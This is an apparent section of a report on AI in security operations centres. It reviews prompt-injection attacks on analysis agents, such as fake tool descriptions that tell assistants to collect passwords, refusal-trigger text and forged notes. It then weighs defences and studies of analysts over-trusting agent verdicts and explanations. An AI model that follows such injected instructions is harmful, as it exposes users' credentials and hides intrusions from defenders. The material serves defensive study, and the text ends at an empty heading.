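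Attackers have already tried to steer coding assistants. Malware with a component called McpInject registered fake tools with the assistants, according to SC Media. Assistants read the descriptions of their tools, and the fake tools' descriptions included an instruction to collect the user's passwords and access keys. The assistant could reach these credentials because the programmer had access to them. Agents that analyse malware have a further weakness, because they may call outside programs to unpack a suspicious file. ESET warned that attackers could hijack those calls to run the malware, according to ITmedia's *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」* (2026).

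Repeated attempts also help the attacker more when the model can act. Injected text has to mislead the model about nearly every trace to hide an intrusion, but it only has to work once to get an account locked. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 20 attempts would give a 64% chance of at least one harmful action. The 5% is illustrative, because none of these experiments measured how often injected text makes a SOC agent take a harmful action. Pandey and Bhujang excluded tools from their study but expect agents with tools to be more exposed.

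### What each defence leaves open

Cohen, Fetterman and SentinelLABS all advise SOCs to treat text from a suspicious file as evidence and never as instructions. That is the right aim, but telling the model to do this only partly achieves it. Pandey and Bhujang used labelling to give the model this instruction in their experiment, and text with imitated structure still ruined 75% of the summaries.

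A stricter defense is to keep hostile text away from the model, which SentinelLABS also recommends that a SOC be ready to do. For example, a program could replace a strange username with "unknown username, 90 characters", so the model never receives any instructions hidden in it. This can also remove evidence, since the web address that carries an injected instruction may contain the only sign of the attack.

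Filters look for suspicious wording. Fetterman argues that malware's messages to AI are always detectable because they have to be in plain text. This is convincing for a comment that openly addresses an AI system, but less so for a forged note that reads like an administrator's real ones, or for a newsletter in tiny type. Deleting the text can also remove a useful clue. In Pandey and Bhujang's experiment, direct commands worked on 5% of summaries with labelling alone and on 15% after the filter had removed suspicious words. A filter should therefore also raise an alert, because few harmless files contain messages meant to manipulate an AI analyst.

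Constrained output stops the attacker's words or links from reaching the analyst through the summary. The model can still choose the wrong fixed answer, which happened in 38% of summaries with imitated structure. The fixed answers should also include one for when the model refuses or can't finish. Those cases should go to a person or another tool, because counting a refusal as "nothing found" would let the GuardBreaker attack succeed.

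Pandey and Bhujang also recommend, but did not test, making the model cite the fields that support any verdict that activity is harmless. A separate program could then reject any verdict that depends on text an outsider can write. This would deal directly with forged notes, though a misled model might cite an irrelevant field instead.

Text addressed to a language model doesn't affect detection methods that don't use one. Schneier notes in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) that fixed rules and checks on a program's behaviour still work against the refusal trick, which mainly threatens systems that send a file to a language model first. The package Cohen examined was supposed to contain only type definitions but ran code during installation, which a simple rule can detect. ESET's Juraj Janosik says in Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon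 prompt in malware to trip AI safety* (2026) that some of these methods may be cheaper and more reliable than a complex AI model. They have their own weaknesses, but using them alongside a language model means an attacker has to defeat two kinds of defence with the same file.

Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the damage an injection can do, but not its chance of succeeding. Talos's Nick Biasini told IT Brew that organisations should be clear about what each agent can access and do, and keep its prompts and responses so that they can reconstruct an attack. A read-only agent can't lock anyone out, whatever a log entry contains. But it can still classify an intrusion as harmless, which is all an attacker needs if the SOC automatically closes alerts based on the agent's verdict.

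## Do analysts catch the tool's mistakes?

A tool's wrong verdicts do little harm if an analyst notices them before anyone acts on them, but many are evidently not caught in time. In an ISC2 survey described in SecureWorld's *Why AI Is Actually Increasing the Cognitive Load on Cyber Teams*, 89% of respondents said AI recommendations had led to incorrect outcomes at their organisations.

One likely cause is automation bias, the tendency to give an automated output more weight than the evidence warrants. Liu and Gao summarise research that divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem that the tool did not flag. *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2024) warns that as SOCs automate more, analysts may stop looking for evidence that would confirm or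 contradict the tool. But an analyst who misses an attack that the tool also missed might have missed it anyway, so measuring the tool's influence requires comparing analysts who use it with analysts who work without it.

### A trial with planted mistakes

Bono (2025) made this comparison with professional analysts in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. The agent examines emails that employees have reported as suspicious and labels each one malicious or harmless, with a short explanation. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent, so the company was testing its own tool.

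The trial randomly assigned 167 analysts from outside Microsoft to three groups. Each analyst judged 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported.

- The control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The aware group (56) saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, and the emails marked malicious came first.
- The blind group (59) saw the emails in the same order as the aware group, but did not know that an agent had sorted them.

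The agent had classified all 93 emails in the collection correctly, so Bono had to create its mistakes. To plant a missed attack, he took a malicious email, changed the verdict to harmless and attached the explanation from a similar harmless email. Each analyst's 25 emails included one attack wrongly marked harmless and one harmless email wrongly marked malicious. The other 23 (four attacks and 19 harmless emails) had correct verdicts. Bono told the aware group that the agent's "malicious" verdicts were about 80% correct and its "harmless" verdicts about 95% correct, which matched the emails they received.

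| Email and verdict | Outcome measured | Aware group | Control group | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, correctly marked malicious | Analyst caught it | 88% | 82% | 0.367 |
| Harmless, correctly marked harmless | Analyst cleared it | 86% | 65% | 0.009 |
| Harmless, wrongly marked malicious | Analyst called it malicious | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |
| Attack, wrongly marked harmless | Analyst missed it | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |

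Each analyst saw one planted attack. About 26 of the 56 analysts who saw the tool's verdicts missed it (46%), compared with about 9 of the 52 controls (17%). The difference of 29 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12 to 46 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts, and supports this with the finding that the aware group spent 53% more time on malicious emails than controls did. The results on planted false alarms are weaker evidence. About half of each group got these emails wrong. The aware group's error rate was 6 points higher, but the interval is wide, from about 13 points lower to 25 points higher.

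A "malicious" verdict gives the analyst something to look for, such as a suspicious link, while a "harmless" verdict suggests there is nothing to find. The language models in Liu and Gao's code experiment were also more likely to accept false assurances than false alarms.

### Better results despite over-reliance

The agent's help still improved the analysts' work overall. Based on the percentages in the table, the average analyst in the aware group found 4.1 of the 5 attacks, the same as the average control, but wrongly called only 3.2 of the 20 harmless emails malicious, compared with 7.1 for controls. The aware group missed more of the planted attacks but slightly fewer of the others.

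Accepting a "harmless" verdict was also a sensible default, given what Bono had told the analysts. Their pay depended on speed and on a score that gave four points for each attack identified and one for each harmless email cleared. On the 20 emails marked harmless, an analyst who accepted every verdict without reading the emails would have scored 19. The aware group averaged about 18.5 and the controls about 15.7. Over-reliance on a good tool can be hard to train away because accepting its verdict is usually right.

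The 29-point difference may not come entirely from the verdicts. For the aware group, the planted attack was always among the last 20 emails, and the rest of those were harmless. The control group saw emails in random order, so the attack could appear anywhere. Fatigue or a run of harmless emails might have made the aware group less watchful, regardless of the verdicts. The blind group saw emails in the same order as the aware group but without the verdicts, so its miss rate on the planted attacks would separate the two explanations, but Bono doesn't report it.

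The planted mistakes may also be easier to catch than real ones. Bono made them from attacks the agent had recognised, and 83% of the controls who saw these attacks recognised them too. The attacks an agent really misses are probably better disguised, and people may miss more of them with or without its help.

### Should analysts skip the emails marked harmless?

Microsoft's product closes the emails it judges harmless, so analysts see only the ones it marks as malicious. Bono supports this design, arguing that having analysts read the rest would add little protection because they tend to agree with the agent.

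His own figures suggest that it brings a good deal. According to Bono, Microsoft's measurements on large samples put the agent's recall at close to 80%. If analysts read only the emails marked malicious, the team finds

0.8 × 0.88 = 70% of the attacks.

If they read everything, they also catch 54% of the attacks that the agent missed, and the team finds

0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.54 = 81%.

Analysts who were supposedly just agreeing with the agent would still find more than half of the attacks it had missed.

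The main argument for skipping unflagged emails is that it saves time. Bono estimates that analysts who see only the flagged emails find 3.1 times as many attacks per minute as controls when the agent's precision and recall are 80% and a fifth of all emails are malicious. The estimate rises to 6.5 times for the original emails, about 12% of which were malicious and on which the agent made no mistakes. In both cases, he attributes 83% of the gain to the shorter queue and 17% to the verdicts and explanations. Much of the gain is simple arithmetic, because when 80% of flagged emails are attacks, compared with 20% of all emails, a queue of flagged emails contains four times as many attacks per email.

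Attacks found per minute is a poor measure of protection, because it ignores the attacks in emails that nobody reads. An agent that flagged only the most blatant attack each day would score very well on it. A manager also needs to know how much work it would take to find the attacks the agent didn't flag.

Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 200 of them attacks. The agent marks 200 emails malicious, and 160 of those are attacks. Analysts who read those 200 emails find about 141 of the attacks. The other 40 attacks are among the 800 emails marked harmless. If analysts read those too, they would find about 22 more attacks but wrongly call about 106 harmless emails malicious. At roughly 50 seconds per email, the aware group's average for the whole queue, this would take 11 hours, or half an hour for each extra attack. The time estimate is only a rough guide, because the same table gives averages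 of 2.8 seconds for malicious emails and 1.8 for harmless ones, which can't both be right if the overall average is 50.5.

Half an hour is well spent if it stops a payroll theft, but each extra attack caught also brings five false alarms. These take little time if the team just deletes the suspicious emails. If each one led to a 75-minute investigation, the average that Prophet Security reports for SOC alerts, catching an extra attack would take nearly seven hours. A SOC that handles such reports quickly should probably read the whole queue when its agent catches only 80% of attacks. Skipping the rest of the queue is easier to justify with a better agent, since at 95% recall, reading it would add less than 3 percentage points.

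Analysts could also read the 800 emails without seeing the verdicts. If they then performed like the controls, they would find about 33 of the 40 attacks instead of 22, but raise about 266 false alarms instead of 106. That is about 14 more false alarms for each additional attack found. A compromise is to show the verdict only after the analyst has decided. Liu and Gao cite evidence from other fields that deciding first reduces over-reliance, though Bono did not test this.

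### A non-significant fall in recall

Bono reports no statistically significant difference in recall between controls and aware analysts who skip the emails marked harmless, and concludes that the productivity gains "imply no protection costs". At 80% agent accuracy, average recall was 79% for controls and 70% for the aware group. After adjusting for the analysts' experience, the estimated fall was 4 points (*p* = 0.497).

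If the agent had no effect on recall, a difference at least this large would turn up by chance in about half of such trials. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the *p*-value, runs from about 16 points lower to 8 points higher, so the result is compatible with no effect but also with a serious loss. A very small trial would almost never find a significant difference, however harmful the tool was.

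One of Bono's research questions was whether recall stays within a narrow band around the manual result, for example 3 points either side. To show this, the whole confidence interval would have to lie inside the band, but even the central estimate lies outside it. If the true difference were zero, the trial would have needed roughly 15 times as many analysts to show that recall stays within 3 points.

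### What other trials with security staff measured

Other trials also report large average gains from AI. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) found that Security Copilot made both novices and professionals faster and more accurate in tasks such as summarising incidents and analysing scripts. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025), 162 administrators worked on the rules that decide who may sign in to a company's systems. Those with an AI agent were 48% more accurate than those without one, and 43% faster at the same accuracy.

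These averages don't measure whether people catch the tool's mistakes. In the phishing trial, average performance rose even though analysts missed far more of the attacks wrongly marked harmless. This problem was detectable only because the trial included planted errors.

Planting errors in a tool's output tests whether analysts catch its mistakes, and self-rated confidence cannot replace that test. Dropzone AI tested 148 security professionals, some with its AI agents and some without, and Help Net Security's *Your SOC is tired, AI isn't* reports that those with AI were faster and more accurate. Both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 on a four-point scale, from which Virtualization Review (2025) inferred that the gains did not come from over-reliance. But people who accept a wrong verdict may feel as sure as people who checked it.

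*LLMs in Cybersecurity* (Pekaric, Zech and Mattson, 2025), a small exploratory study, compared two focus groups, one of which used a language model. The model made people more accurate at routine decisions, such as spotting phishing emails. On harder tasks, such as matching defences to advanced attackers, the model's users sometimes followed its incorrect suggestions, according to Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025). The study also found that the model could make people's judgements less diverse. A second reviewer would then be a weaker safeguard, since two analysts who consult the same model may make the same mistake. Inexperienced users may be at particular risk. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026), a study of 12 analysts and 12 students, found that novices sometimes accepted the tool's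 written reasons uncritically.

### First impressions that last

Bono gave his analysts accuracy figures in advance and no feedback, so they had little to learn about the agent. In daily work, analysts form their own opinion of a tool from its successes and failures. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) studied this in a simulated SOC, where participants judged a series of alerts with an AI tool's recommendations. Some alerts were clearly harmless, some clearly attacks, and others ambiguous or misleading.

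Participants who received correct recommendations from the tool early on often came to accept its recommendations almost automatically. They decided faster, overrode the tool less and called their decisions "obvious". Participants who met errors early tended to keep checking and overriding the tool even after it began to perform well. Once either habit formed, it usually lasted, and serious failures changed people's minds more than gradual improvement did.

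A single early error shouldn't lower an analyst's trust for long. Suppose an analyst starts with as much trust as if the tool had been right on 8 of 10 earlier alerts. One error should lower the estimate to 8 of 11, or 73%. After 20 correct verdicts in a row, the estimate should rise to 28 of 31, or 90%. An analyst who still overrides the tool as often as they did right after the error has not learned from those 20 alerts.

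Participants also accepted recommendations more often when the tool phrased them assertively, and some mentioned its tone when they explained their decisions. Confident wording could temporarily persuade sceptics, while cautious wording confirmed their doubts. Participants began accepting recommendations automatically sooner when they saw a long run of high-confidence ones.

These findings are plausible, but the evidence is thin. The methods section doesn't give the number of participants, and the results include no statistical tests. Not all participants were professional analysts. Malamas and Koutras write that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, with the same system behaviour. If so, everyone faced the same early errors, and the sceptics may have been the people who noticed them. Careful people would notice more early errors and also check more later, even if the early errors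 had no effect on them.

### Rare attacks are harder to notice

The more attacks a tool stops, the fewer remain for analysts to find. *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) tested the effect of rarer attacks in simulated office work. Participants handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks at the 1% rate were significantly more likely to succeed. Kaspersky, a security company, reports that there were 33 participants, all students. Each person in the 1% condition would have seen only three attacks, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

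Research on other kinds of searching also finds that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people found a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. At 2%, they were less ready to report a target, decided sooner that there was none, and looked at fewer objects. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of rare targets. It also describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including pairing searchers and forcing slower responses. Only mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and it also increased false alarms. A SOC could try this with simulated attacks.

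One experiment with security alerts seems to contradict this. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) analysed the decisions of 51 people, recruited mostly from a US university's computing courses and mailing lists. Each judged 50 alerts about accounts that had logged in from two distant cities within an impossibly short time. Half of the alerts were false for one group and 86% for the other, which left the second group with seven real ones. The second group took 40% longer, and a median of 33% of its escalations were real attacks, compared with 80% in the first group. The groups did not differ significantly in the share of attacks they caught.

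The second group's precision was lower because it had far more false alarms, which doesn't show that it judged alerts less well. Based on the groups' average scores, it wrongly escalated only about 23% of its false alarms, compared with about 28% for the first group. On average it also caught fewer of the attacks, 69% compared with 78%. This difference could be chance (*p* = 0.098), and the medians slightly favoured the second group, but escalating less of everything is what the low-prevalence effect predicts. Both groups rated their confidence at 3.84 out of 5, so their confidence did not reflect the difference in precision.

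Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox" in automation, in which people become more likely to miss the remaining attacks as a tool removes more of them. This reduces the benefit of a better tool but doesn't necessarily cancel it. If the phishing agent's recall rose from 80% to 95% and the share of its misses that analysts caught consequently fell from 54% to 20%, the share of attacks the team found would still rise from 81% to 85%. However, human review would add only 1 percentage point of protection instead of 11, so a SOC with a very good tool can't count on its analysts as much of a second line of defence.

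### Attacks on attention and trust

Attackers can deliberately make analysts' errors more likely by triggering false alerts. In *An Achilles' Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001) showed how to do this with Snort, a program that compares network traffic with a list of attack patterns. Because the list is public, anyone can send harmless traffic that matches it. The researchers' tool imitated almost all of Snort's patterns, enough to raise several hundred different alarms. Another tool of the time, Stick, could produce 450 alarms in two seconds.

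An intruder can use false alerts to hide a real attack. Suppose a SOC receives 100 alerts a day and can investigate 50 of them, chosen at random. A real attack has a 50% chance of being investigated. If the intruder adds 900 false alerts a day, the chance falls to 5%. An AI agent could process the extra alerts without tiring, but at the 11 cents per alert that the AIDA system cost in its benchmark, 100,000 false alerts would add $11,000.

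A slower method trains analysts to ignore one type of alert. The intruder repeatedly triggers it with harmless activity until the staff mark it as a false positive or filter it out, and then uses the same activity in a real attack. The analyst who dismissed the payroll clerk's login had learned to do so from thirty genuine holiday alerts, but an intruder could have produced similar alerts deliberately. Patton and colleagues also warn that false alerts can frame an innocent party or discredit all the evidence the system has recorded. They tested the software, not its users, so these effects on people are predictions.

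Earlier experiments that Layman and Roden review make the predictions plausible. People who were told that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time responded to about that percentage of its alarms, which meant ignoring some correct ones. If an alarm is right 75% of the time and people follow a random 75% of its alarms, they make the right decision only 62.5% of the time, compared with 75% if they always follow it. When people had no way to check an alarm, they tended to follow every alarm or ignore them all. An intruder who floods the queue with false alerts pushes analysts towards ignoring alerts.

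Patton and colleagues proposed that detection software check whether suspicious traffic belongs to a genuine connection, since many forged alerts came from isolated data packets. This stops the crudest floods of forged alerts, but an attacker could still pass the check by opening a real connection and sending harmless imitations of attacks through it.

Intruders can also benefit from too much trust. If a tool's early successes lead analysts to accept its verdicts automatically, as Malamas and Koutras suggest, an intruder might send it some easy attacks to catch before trying one designed to fool it. Nobody has shown that this works on analysts. But fooling the tool already helps an attacker get past the analyst checking it. In Bono's trial, 17% of the analysts who worked unaided missed the attacks that the agent had marked harmless, compared with 46% of those who saw its verdict.

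## Do explanations and confidence scores improve reliance?

Many security tools show an explanation or a confidence score next to each verdict, partly to help analysts notice when the verdict is wrong. In Bono's phishing trial, the analysts had an explanation for every verdict but still missed 46% of the planted attacks.

An explanation can make users trust a tool more, or it can help them tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a tool gives 100 verdicts, 80 of them right, and an analyst accepts 70% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones. A persuasive explanation that raises both rates to 90% increases the analyst's correct decisions from 62 to 74, but it also increases the number of wrong verdicts accepted from 14 to 18. An informative explanation might keep acceptance of right verdicts at 70% and cut acceptance of wrong ones to 30%. The analyst would then make 70 correct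 decisions and accept only 6 wrong verdicts. A SOC that measured only average accuracy would choose the persuasive explanation, even though its analysts would accept more wrong verdicts.

### Good arguments for wrong answers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) measured the two effects separately in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave five groups of 25 high-school graduates eight difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with answers from DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Four of the answers were wrong. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem, and they earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

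The table gives percentages. The figures for wrong answers follow from the published accuracy, since half of the answers were wrong.

| Shown with the problem | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61 | 53 | 54 |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 65 | 52 | 56 |
| Answer and full reasoning | 76 | 55 | 60 |
| Answer and arguments for it | 75 | 58 | 58 |
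| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68 | 47 | 60 |

Showing people arguments for the answer made them accept more answers, both right and wrong. A second language model wrote these arguments afterwards to defend the answer, whether or not it was right. Showing arguments both for and against the answer reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 6 percentage points, but the margin of error is around 14 points because each group judged wrong answers only about 100 times.

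Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support this weakly, because the full reasoning produced the same overall accuracy as the two-sided explanation. Guessing would have produced 50% accuracy, so no explanation helped much when people couldn't check the answer.

### When "90%" means 60%

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often predictions with that score are correct. Suppose a detector gives 100 alerts a score of 90%, and 60 of them turn out to be attacks. An analyst who takes the score literally expects 10 false alarms and gets 40. After a few weeks, the analyst may start to ignore all the scores, including those that are accurate.

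Engineers can correct this after training without changing the detector. They take alerts that it has not trained on and whose true causes they know, compare the scores with the outcomes, and fit a rule that converts one into the other. Platt scaling uses an S-shaped curve:

corrected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*as* + *b*)</sup>)

Here, *s* is the original score, and the engineers choose *a* and *b* to fit the known outcomes as closely as possible. With *a* = 6.5 and *b* = −5.45, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.60, 0.7 becomes 0.29 and 0.5 becomes 0.10. Another method, isotonic regression, fits a step function that never decreases. It can correct more irregular errors but generally needs more data.

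Corrected scores can become inaccurate again through drift. Suppose 60 attacks and 40 harmless logins a month receive a corrected score of 60%. The company then changes its remote-access service, and the number of harmless logins with that score rises to 120. Only 60 of the 180 alerts are now attacks, or 33%, but the screen still shows 60%. A vendor's correction can be wrong from the day of installation if attacks are rarer at the customer than in the vendor's data. The SOC can repeat the correction with recent alerts if somebody has established what caused them.

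Even a perfectly calibrated score may be useless. If 1% of alerts are attacks, a tool that gives every alert a score of 1% is calibrated but doesn't help anyone find the attacks. Calibration also describes groups of alerts, not individual ones. If 10 alerts each score 60%, about 6 should be attacks, but the scores don't show which ones. And if an intruder designs a login to score 5%, the attack rate for the 5% group doesn't apply to that login. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores helped people match their trust to the model's reliability but didn't improve their decisions.

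### Trust signals tested on simulated analysts

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose showing analysts a calibrated score, a label for low, medium or high uncertainty, and a recommendation to escalate or close the alert. They compared this display with one showing only the verdict and another showing the uncalibrated score. They generated the alerts by running a public data set of network traffic through two standard kinds of detector.

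Chowdhury and Tanvir simulated analysts instead of testing real ones, using a fixed rule for each display. When the display showed only the verdict, the simulated analyst escalated alerts that scored at least 0.5. When it showed the uncorrected score, the threshold was 0.7, on the assumption that people act only when confidence looks high. For the proposed display, the threshold was about 0.09, based on treating a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm. They plan a study with 40 people.

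With one detector, a random forest, the proposed display reduced missed attacks from 27,400 to 77 compared with the verdict alone, but raised false alarms from 12,034 to 18,007. The lower threshold of 0.09 probably explains most of this. Calibration leaves the alerts in essentially the same order, so a suitable threshold on the uncalibrated scores would have led to nearly the same decisions. The simulated analyst was also supposed to escalate every alert labeled as highly uncertain, but this changed no decisions because those alerts scored between 0.45 and 0.55, already above the threshold.

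Chowdhury and Tanvir also conclude that showing uncorrected scores makes analysts miss more attacks, but this follows from their assumption that analysts would wait for a score of 0.7. Even with that assumption, the random forest's missed attacks rose by only 109, and its total cost fell slightly because there were fewer false alarms. Only an experiment with people can show whether analysts follow the rules used in the simulation.

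### What analysts say they want

Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, did ask people. They surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24, including nine from Tier 1, eleven from Tier 2 and four from Tier 3. The preferences they describe differ by role:

- Tier 1 analysts wanted a short summary, any match with a known threat and a recommended next step.
- Tier 2 analysts wanted an account of how several alerts fitted together as stages of one attack.
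- Tier 3 analysts wanted to see how the model worked, how uncertain it was and how it behaved over time.

Interviewees also wanted explanations to refer to their own organisation. One manager wanted to know what evidence supported a percentage, such as the logs or past incidents behind a 92% score for phishing. Few interviewees mentioned using detailed charts of each feature's contribution while sorting alerts. Rastogi and colleagues therefore recommend a brief explanation that analysts can expand, which seems sensible for people who have a minute or two per alert.

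These preferences show what analysts would read, but not whether it would help them catch errors. One interviewee thought that extra information with 60% accuracy would still save time about 60% of the time, and that analysts would learn from experience when it was wrong. That depends on analysts recognising when the information is wrong, which they often fail to do.

Based on the interviews, Rastogi and colleagues also proposed that trust rises with the amount of detail, peaks, and then falls as the detail becomes overwhelming. But in the scores they published, average trust only rises, from 4.8 out of 10 for low detail to 6.5 for medium and 8.3 for high. They published only some of the scores, which they had derived from interview remarks, so this is weak evidence for either pattern.

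The paper reports performance only from a pilot in which analysts sorted ten alerts, and it doesn't state how many people took part. Explanations adapted to the analyst's role cut the average time from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes, and analysts' trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time, up from 64% with basic explanations. Such a match is desirable only if the model's confidence is calibrated. Analysts would be overconfident if they matched a detector that is right only 60% of the time when it reports 90% confidence.

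### What happened when people used the explanations

Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, measured performance more directly. In her study, 12 analysts and 12 students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each of four kinds of explanation. These were a bar showing the model's confidence, a written rationale of two or three sentences, a counterfactual, and a hybrid. The counterfactual stated what would have changed the verdict, for example that the alert would have had lower priority if the address were not on a threat list. The hybrid showed the confidence bar and let users open a written rationale.

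| Explanation | Correct decisions (%) | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) | Trust (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65 | 18.4 | 37.5 | 54.2 |
| Written rationale | 71 | 16.7 | 42.1 | 62.7 |
| Counterfactual | 78 | 21.2 | 58.3 | 71.4 |
| Hybrid | 82 | 19.1 | 49.6 | 77.9 |

The hybrid and counterfactual explanations led to significantly more correct decisions than the other two, but required more mental effort. The difference between the hybrid and the counterfactual could be due to chance. The last measure, which Rajhans calls "trust calibration", comes from a questionnaire about how much people trusted the system. It doesn't compare their trust with the system's accuracy.

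The study can't show whether explanations improved participants' judgement or just persuaded them to follow the AI. Rajhans doesn't report how often the AI's recommendations were right. If most were right, explanations that only made people more compliant would have raised both trust and accuracy. Participants changed their decisions most often with the hybrid style (23% of the time), but they could have changed from a right decision to a wrong one. The study also had no group without explanations, so its results only compare one style with another.

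In another experiment, accuracy rose but trust did not. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that selects the most relevant details of an alert. The display shows how each detail counts for or against each type of attack, and the user decides how to classify the alert. Thirteen people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system, classified four alerts with all the details and four with the selected details. With the selected details, accuracy rose from 65% to 87% and the average time fell from 187 to 142 seconds, while the average rating of trust in the explanations went from 5.23 to 4.95.

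The gain is promising but comes from very few alerts. Of the 11 additional correct answers, 7 came from one difficult alert per person. Participants had explanations in both conditions, so the benefit probably came from having less to read. When Singh and colleagues let participants switch back to the full details, accuracy returned to 65%, but this condition always came last, so people may have been tired.

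### Manipulated explanations

Attackers can target the explanation as well as the verdict. In 2020, Aditya Kuppa and Nhien-An Le-Khac showed on security data that an attacker could alter an input to change the explanation without changing the verdict, or to manipulate both at once. For example, an intruder's login might still score 0.95, but the explanation would emphasise the unusual hour instead of the foreign address. An analyst who knows that the payroll clerk is working late might then close the alert.

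Explanation methods can also be manipulated. LIME, a widely used method, makes many slightly altered copies of an input and measures how the model's score changes. Someone who controls the model could make it detect these copies and score them by a harmless-looking rule, so that the explanation describes that rule instead of the one applied to real inputs.

Language models have made explanations easier to manipulate, because an attacker can now influence an explanation with ordinary text. In the payroll example, the forged administrator's note could both mislead the model and supply the explanation the analyst sees.

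A model's written reasoning may not reveal such influence. Palod and colleagues cite evidence that this reasoning doesn't necessarily reflect how the model computed its answer. An analyst is safer checking the facts in an explanation against the original records than judging whether the reasoning sounds right.

### Explanations that are quick to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps the user verify the answer. A list of the features that most influenced a detector's verdict can be accurate even when the verdict is wrong.

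Fok and Weld reviewed 29 comparisons from earlier studies to see when a person and an AI together did better than either alone. This happened in all five comparisons where the explanation let the person verify the AI's answer. It also happened in three of the other 24, but in those three, showing the AI's answer and confidence score without an explanation had the same effect. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, already knowing the results, so the pattern may be weaker than it appears.

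Experiments with mazes support the argument more directly. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) asked people to find which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route crossed a wall.

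The highlighted route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but people accepted fewer wrong answers in the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares. Solving a maze that size takes a long time, while checking whether a marked route crosses a wall is much quicker. When the same route appeared as written directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted about as many wrong answers as they did with no explanation. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, they accepted none, though only 15 people saw that version.

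In a SOC, explanations should therefore help most with long investigations. Analysts in Bono's trial spent less than a minute on an average email, so an explanation could save them little effort. But if an agent completes an investigation that would take a person 75 minutes, and links each claim in its report to the original record, an analyst might check the main claims in five minutes. If the report concluded that the clerk's login was malicious, for example, the analyst could open the mailbox record and see the forwarding rule.

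A "harmless" verdict is harder to check, because the agent may have missed evidence in places it never looked. In the ALERT-BENCH tests, most wrong dismissals came after the agent had found some records, so an explanation could have linked only to genuine records and still supported the wrong verdict. The explanation should also list the searches the agent ran, which of them returned nothing, and which sources it didn't consult. An analyst could then notice in seconds that the agent had never opened the clerk's mailbox.

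Analysts also need a reason to check. When Vasconcelos and colleagues raised the bonus for each correctly solved maze from 1 cent to 50 cents, people accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers. A SOC that expects each analyst to approve a verdict every 72 seconds gives them a reason not to check, and they may never open the records, even if the agent makes that easy.

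## How do analysts use and judge these tools in live operations?

Analysts in a working SOC often decide which cases to bring to a tool and may never learn which of its answers were wrong, whereas researchers running an experiment choose the alerts and know the right answers. To study everyday use, researchers have interviewed practitioners, read their queries and online posts, and taken jobs in SOCs.

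### Earlier complaints about false alarms

Before language models, SOC staff complained mainly about false alarms. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic titled their 2022 study of 21 practitioners *99% False Positives*. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) cites it among the studies that found little use of machine learning in SOCs. Practitioners considered the alarms unreliable and thought the models could not be tested well enough for high-security work.

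Mink and colleagues studied 18 practitioners' views on machine-learning tools in 2023. Analysts preferred tools that complemented their existing rules and gave explanations they could check, according to *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026). In 2019, Kokulu and colleagues found that practitioners were troubled less by false alarms than by organisational problems, such as managers caring about metrics while analysts cared about usable tools.

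### What analysts ask a language model

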